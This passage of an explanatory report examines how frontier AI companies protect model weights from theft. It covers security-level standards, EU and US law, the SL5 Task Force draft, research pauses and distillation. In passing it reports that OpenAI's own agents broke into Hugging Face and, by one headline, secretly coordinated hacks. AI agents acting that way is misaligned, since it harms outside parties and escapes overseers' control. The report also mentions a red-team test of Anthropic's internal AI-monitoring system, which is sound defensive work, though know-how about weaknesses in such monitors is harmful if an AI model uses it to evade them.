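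These scores do not measure how hard the weights are to steal. They cover every kind of catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that companies may not do what they write. A company could protect its weights well and write a vague document, or the reverse. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite.

Outsiders can learn some things about a company's security without its help by testing its websites and apps, reading court records and studying what it discloses after a break-in. Hacktron's intrusion showed that OpenAI's sign-in system had a serious flaw in July 2026. A successful attack proves there was a way in, but a year without known attacks is weaker evidence of good security, because the attackers may have been skilled enough to avoid detection.

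Anthropic holds several security certificates, such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2, for which auditors check that a company manages security systematically and follows its own procedures. These checks are useful, but the auditors don't try to steal a model with a state's resources, so the certificates don't show whether Anthropic could stop such an attack. Anthropic's own audits have done more. The company reports that reviewers of its first design for ASL-3 suggested important improvements, but it doesn't describe them.

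Only people whom the company lets in can find out who can read the weights, how much data can leave the servers and whether old copies remain on forgotten disks. They can also test the systems by attacking them, though this is weak evidence of how well the systems would withstand much stronger attackers. By RAND's definitions, a realistic test of SL4 would take 100 specialists working for a year, and one such test would not be enough. If each attempt had a 45 percent chance of getting the weights, five independent attempts would still all fail about 5 percent of the time. A developer that has passed five tests therefore cannot rule out quite a high chance that a sixth team would succeed.

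Publishing full results would help attackers, so some secrecy is justified. Anthropic's policy deals with this sensibly by letting external reviewers read its Risk Reports with almost nothing removed, then state publicly whether they agree with the conclusions and whether the redactions hide anything that matters to their disagreements. Such a reviewer could have judged the six redacted caveats for the public. But thezvi reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose Anthropic's board, had the power to request a review of the August report and did not. One part of Anthropic's defences did get an outside test earlier in the year, when a staff member from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed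 only some of them by August.

### What the law requires

No law in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to reach a particular RAND level. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty. Since August 2025 it has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand information about compliance and to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

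Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Each signatory defines a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the company should expect. An earlier draft asked for security equivalent to SL3, but the final text leaves the level to the company. The final text does list measures for protecting unreleased weights, such as encryption, a register of every place where they are stored, and close review of any software that can read them unencrypted. A model is exempt if a more capable one is freely available for download.

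OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers. This may still be compatible with the code, which mentions insiders but doesn't specify how capable an insider the company has to stop.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they keep insiders and outsiders from altering or copying unreleased weights. Stelling and colleagues note that breaking the framework can cost up to $1 million per violation, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer the rule covers. A developer that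 promises little also runs less risk of a fine, so the law could encourage the vague wording that earned low scores in SaferAI's study.

The two systems also have different rules for reporting theft. Signatories of the EU code have to report a serious breach, including the copying of a model's weights, within five days of learning about it. In California, developers have to report unauthorised copying of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If an intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would probably not have to report the theft there, even after discovering it.

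New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and imposes fines for violations, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The White House accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. If the auditors examine how each company protects its model weights, and the companies agree to publish the findings, readers could use those findings to compare companies instead of relying on ratings from unnamed sources.

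## What would it take to withstand the most capable states, and is the lost speed worth it?

The security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, about two levels short of a system that might stop a leading state's top-priority operation. In March 2026 a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force published a first draft of what closing that gap would require. Much of it would slow research, and even people who see the same danger differ on how much speed is worth giving up.

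### A standard for the top level

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes preparations that would let a company switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, with 2028 or 2029 as the target. It does not recommend operating at SL5 now. Its main example is a company whose models are close to automating AI research, because a state that stole such a model could use it to speed up its own research. Security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, as did a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, but they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

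The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency. Many entries in the catalogue contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one entry limits unescorted access to a building to people with a suitable clearance, and the overlay specifies which clearance. A company that already follows the catalogue can therefore see what SL5 would add.

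This first version covers only the measures that take years to prepare, mainly secure buildings, specialised hardware and vetted staff. A chip maker has to add security features before it finishes the design, so a customer who asks later must wait for the next generation. A company also can't quickly turn an ordinary office into one that resists eavesdropping. Later versions will cover most of the other controls.

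### How a company would work at SL5

Under the draft, development takes place on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the machines that hold the most sensitive weights sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. The table shows four of the controls.

| Control | Requirement | Main effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| SC-7(10), outgoing data | Hardware caps how much can leave an enclave | Models can send out only part of what they write |
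| CM-7(5), approved software | Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave | Nobody can experiment interactively with the weights |
| PE-2(3), unescorted access | Only staff with the highest clearance enter secure areas alone, and two must always be present | Everyone else needs an escort |
| SA-4, purchasing | Chips protect weights even from the machine they are in; shielded racks block radio signals | Buyers negotiate with chip makers years ahead |

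The draft gives no number for the cap on outgoing data, but the cap might have to be tight. To make copying a two-terabyte model take two years, a company would have to limit outgoing data to about 32 kilobytes, or roughly 8,000 tokens, a second. A thousand AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each would produce about six times that much. If a thief could compress the model 14-fold, only about 11 such agents could run within the safe limit.

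The draft acknowledges that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and requires other controls if they are not. It also suggests reducing the output by having the protected model send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside the enclave would carry out.

The rule on signed code would probably annoy researchers most. Outside the enclaves they could still run unreviewed code on confined machines. But someone studying a model's inner workings would have to write a program elsewhere, have it tested and signed, and only then run it on the weights. A small mistake could mean repeating the whole process. Signing each program is also not enough, because an attacker might combine several approved operations, each harmless on its own, to leak the weights. The draft suggests having the chip's firmware check that operations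 run in an approved order.

The staffing rules seem to conflict with the way the company is supposed to work. Every place where people can use the network, including offices, has to be a secure area built to the standards for rooms that hold American intelligence secrets. Such rooms normally have no windows, and wireless devices are banned. The draft sorts staff into five tiers, and only the fifth, the few people who look after the weights, may be in a secure area unescorted. Read literally, the rules would require a company with hundreds of researchers to have either hundreds of people in the top tier or a great many escorts.

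The hardware does not fully exist yet. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor to help isolate their memory, whereas the draft calls for the AI chip itself to block access from the rest of the machine. The shielded racks are more familiar technology. They must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

The task force lists problems it has not solved. It doubts that private companies can vet staff well enough without the government, and it says that nobody can reliably detect training data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker. It also bars direct network connections between enclaves, so large amounts of data would have to move between sites on encrypted disks. Developers might therefore have to stop training one model across several data centres, though the task force speculates in its draft that some kinds of training could exchange updates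 by disk once a day.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will probably not be ready before AI automates AI research unless something changes. Even a well-prepared company would need up to six months to switch to it. A company that waited until it had a model worth stealing would have to leave the model exposed during the switch or stop using it.

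### Nevo's national sprint

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by IFP, Sella Nevo argues that companies will not reach that level alone. Nevo was the lead author of the RAND study that defined the security levels. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. Nevo therefore wants the White House to coordinate a two- to three-year effort covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and security operations.

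The largest item is a secure data centre. The government would first study whether one is feasible, then build small pilot facilities that run finished models but don't train new ones. In an emergency, these could also house models that turn out to be dangerous after training, which would partly solve the problem of the six-month switch. Full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories.

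Nevo also proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and the credentials of real employees. This may be the most useful part of the proposal, since it would test security realistically, which security certificates don't. The attacks could also start before any construction begins.

Like the task force, Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5 without having to use it yet. Developing the tools does not by itself slow anyone down. This makes the proposal easier to accept but postpones the argument about speed until someone has to decide whether to use the tools.

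The government made a modest start in July 2026, when it published a draft of NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). The draft compares the threats to AI data centres with those to older supercomputers and makes basic recommendations. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), it responds to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centres.

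### What security has already cost in speed

Nobody has run a frontier AI company at SL5, so nobody knows how much that level of security would slow research. The best evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic had to improve their defences quickly.

Right after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code and reviewed the remaining work case by case. In August it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety, and that it denied the pause was a response to the Hugging Face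 incident alone. OpenAI had also concluded that a new model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which its policy called for a pause.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was delaying Astra's release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), on 18 August much of the research on Astra and on hacking was still waiting for stronger protections, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold. The company restarted that run ten days later and began releasing Astra on 3 September. It again paused work on its most capable models after the incident of 20 September.

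The delays affected staff as well as machines. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* (2026) describes an August conference talk at which OpenAI's staff said many teams had put other work on hold to improve security. This fits a claim by one of Reuters's sources that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers.

Anthropic announced similar steps on 31 August in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It halted outside cyber evaluations, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and reassigned roughly 150 engineers. If those engineers spent three months on the work, they put in about 37 person-years, one and a half times the effort that went into the whole proof of seL4.

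Neither company has said how much later its models came out as a result. The measures were mainly meant to contain the companies' own models, although many would also hinder a spy. The lost time came from urgent repairs at companies near SL3. A company that planned the same repairs in advance might lose less time, while full isolation would slow it down much more.

### Is a lead worth anything if someone can steal it?

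In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee who had warned its board about Chinese spies, made the best-known case for accepting the delay. He argued that the United States gains nothing from enormous investments in chips and researchers if China can copy the result, and that even if security slowed American research by 10 percent, that would be better than losing the whole advantage.

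He feared most that a state would steal a model capable of automating AI research. The thief could then catch up at once, and both countries would race ahead with no time for safety. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave room for caution, but not a lead of one or two months. He also argued for starting early, because the government will eventually demand strict security, and imposing it all at once would disrupt research far more. OpenAI's experience over the summer gives this some support, since the company had to stop work to fix problems its staff had raised years before.

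The comparison between 90 percent and nothing is too simple, however, because it depends on theft being almost certain without the extra security and unlikely with it. Aschenbrenner himself cites a security expert who thought that even after an all-out private effort to protect the weights, China could probably still steal them if it made the theft its top priority. Reducing the chance of theft to below 10 percent would take something close to a government project. A company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown might therefore stop routine espionage and still lose its best model to a determined state.

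Sceptics go further and doubt that any measures can protect a file in constant use from such a state. The machines have to read the weights for every token, and people have to maintain the machines. An attacker who can keep trying for years needs to succeed only once. Some of the experts RAND interviewed held this view. Sceptics also expect companies to find the full requirements intolerable, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. They have some reason to worry, because the SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings. The task force lists the value of such self-certification among its open questions.

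Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, takes a position between these two in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He accepts that a company can't achieve perfect security or protect everything. But he thinks the weights are a good thing to focus on protecting, because they are very large and hardly anyone needs to handle them directly. Most researchers can work as customers do, by sending a model requests and reading its answers. A company can therefore restrict what passes through the data centre's cables without stopping most useful work. It only has to make stealing the weights much more expensive than training a similar model.

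Brundage argues that strong protection is possible because internet security already depends on a small number of secret keys worth billions of dollars, and their owners routinely keep them safe. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody has yet built the secure weight module that would protect a model in the same way. But it shows what to aim for, and Brundage wants governments to help pay for better confidential computing and for secure software that several companies can share.

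Brundage thinks that protecting most research secrets would be too burdensome, because someone can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. Aschenbrenner replies that only dozens of people need the details of a given breakthrough, and that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But trading firms have had less reason to fear foreign intelligence services, and they don't depend on researchers sharing ideas across a whole company. Brundage seems more realistic, at least for broad ideas, though a company can still restrict access to the code and detailed settings that make an idea work.

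### Who should bear the delay?

Even if strict security would help the country, it may not help the first company to adopt it. If one of several evenly matched developers slows down by 10 percent, it will be about 1.2 months behind the others after a year and may lose customers and researchers to them. Brundage says no company could accept a 50 percent slowdown, and Will DePue thought OpenAI's leaders could not accept even much smaller slowdowns.

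If every American developer slowed equally, none would lose ground to another. Aschenbrenner describes this as a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone would gain from restraint but whoever slows down first would fall behind. Gupta quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, as saying that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

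Brianna Rosen says that resisting a state would mean isolating systems, tightening supply chains and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow the companies down. She stresses that the government would have to provide classified threat assessments and expert help in return. These two demands fit together, because a company can't prepare for attacks that the government keeps secret, and the government has little reason to share such secrets with a company that is free to ignore them.

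Government help also has limits. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the American government itself. Brundage adds that a rule requiring clearances for everyone at a frontier company would be unworkable because so many key researchers are not citizens. An American rule would keep companies from falling behind domestic rivals that neglect security, but foreign developers could continue at full speed.

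### Can rivals get the same thing without stealing it?

Some people object to putting this much effort into protecting weights, because rivals have easier ways to get a similar model. They can train their own model to imitate the protected one's answers, which is called distillation, or wait for someone to publish a similar one.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI officially supported this objection in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy. The agencies believe distillation has greatly shortened the time these companies need to develop a model. Moonshot,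 for example, allegedly used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

Limits on outgoing data would do little to stop this. Five billion tokens take up about 20 gigabytes, 1 percent of the size of a two-terabyte model, and they leave as answers to paying customers. According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over many accounts and used resellers that hide where customers are.

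The warning is too imprecise to show how much the companies gained. It says that DeepSeek used GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 only in August 2025, so at least some of the dates must be wrong. The agencies also had a reason to stress foreign copying. Lawfare reported that China's embassy had called earlier American accusations "pure slander".

Developers can partly defend against distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as accounts that are active day and night and new subscriptions that reach their usage limits immediately. The agencies suggest quietly giving suspected copiers worse answers or a weaker model. An ordinary customer with unusual habits might then get bad answers without knowing why. Lawfare is sceptical of the government's wider response and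 compares it to the measures that failed to stop two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft.

Measurements of the gap give the objection more support. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Two months later Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. Greg Brockman more recently estimated that the gap in hacking ability was also a few months. Michigan Public (2026) cites a Stanford report from this spring that describes the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". Aschenbrenner had expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. Whether they leaked those secrets or he overestimated their value, the companies now have less of a lead to protect.

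But similar scores do not make two models equally useful. A White House memo from April, described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), said only that the copied models "appear to match" American ones. Moonshot concedes that Kimi K3 is weaker overall than the best closed models, despite the data Moonshot allegedly took from one of them. Brundage likewise notes that DeepSeek's R1 did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests, even if DeepSeek trained it on their answers.

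Distillation also works only on a model that outsiders can query. A developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Outsiders can't distill an unreleased model, and they may wait a long time for an open equivalent, particularly if open models owe some of their progress to distillation. A thief who takes the weights gets the model immediately. The SL5 draft is mainly meant to protect such unreleased models.

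The objection is therefore strong when a developer would spend heavily to protect a model that anyone can already use and that open models will match within months, but weak when the model is unreleased and could speed up AI research.

### How much delay is worth accepting?

The disagreement depends on a few numbers. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its closest foreign rival, and a theft would erase the whole lead. If the chance of theft is 40 percent, the expected lead is 60 percent of six months, or 3.6 months. If better security reduces the chance to 10 percent, the expected lead rises by 1.8 months, to 5.4 months.

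If the security delays the company by much more than that, protecting the lead is not a good enough reason for it. The exact limit is two months, because a delay makes no difference in the cases where a thief erases the lead anyway. With a two-month delay, the company has a 90 percent chance of keeping a four-month lead, so its expected lead is again 3.6 months.

More generally, if L is the lead, p the chance of theft without the extra security and q the chance with it, the longest delay worth accepting is

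L × (p − q) / (1 − q)

The table gives some other cases.

| Lead | Chance of theft without extra security | Chance with it | Expected lead saved, before any delay | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 40% | 10% | 1.8 months | 2 months |
| 3 months | 40% | 10% | 0.9 months | 1 month |
| 12 months | 40% | 10% | 3.6 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 40% | 30% | 0.6 months | 0.9 months |
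| 6 months | 90% | 50% | 2.4 months | 4.8 months |

The last row is close to Aschenbrenner's view. Someone who thinks theft is nearly certain should accept a long delay even for security that fails half the time. The row above it is closer to the sceptics' view, since security that hardly reduces the risk justifies hardly any delay. Nobody has measured these chances, so the calculation can't settle who is right, but it does show that OpenAI's two-week pause was short compared with the delay a six-month lead might justify. In the first case, a 10 percent slowdown would be worth accepting for one year, which loses 1.2 months, but not for two years, which loses 2.4 months.

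If distillation or open models would soon halve the lead anyway, the second row applies and the acceptable delay falls to a month. An unreleased model may have a longer lead, in which case the third row is more appropriate.

The calculation treats every month of lead as equally valuable. Aschenbrenner would object that a few months could be decisive once AI automates research, and that a thief with more computing power might overtake the victim instead of drawing level. In other cases a theft would do less damage than the calculation assumes, because the thief may lack the chips to run the model widely and the victim can regain its lead with its next model. A state will also try harder to steal a model as it becomes more valuable, so the chance of theft is not fixed.

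The calculation also includes only the harm of losing a lead. Security that keeps spies from copying a model can also keep them from altering it, and a company that trains and sells a secretly sabotaged model may suffer more than one that loses a few months' lead. Misuse is probably the strongest reason to accept a longer delay. If a model could help its user make a biological weapon, a theft could be disastrous even if the developer had no lead, particularly if the thief published the weights.
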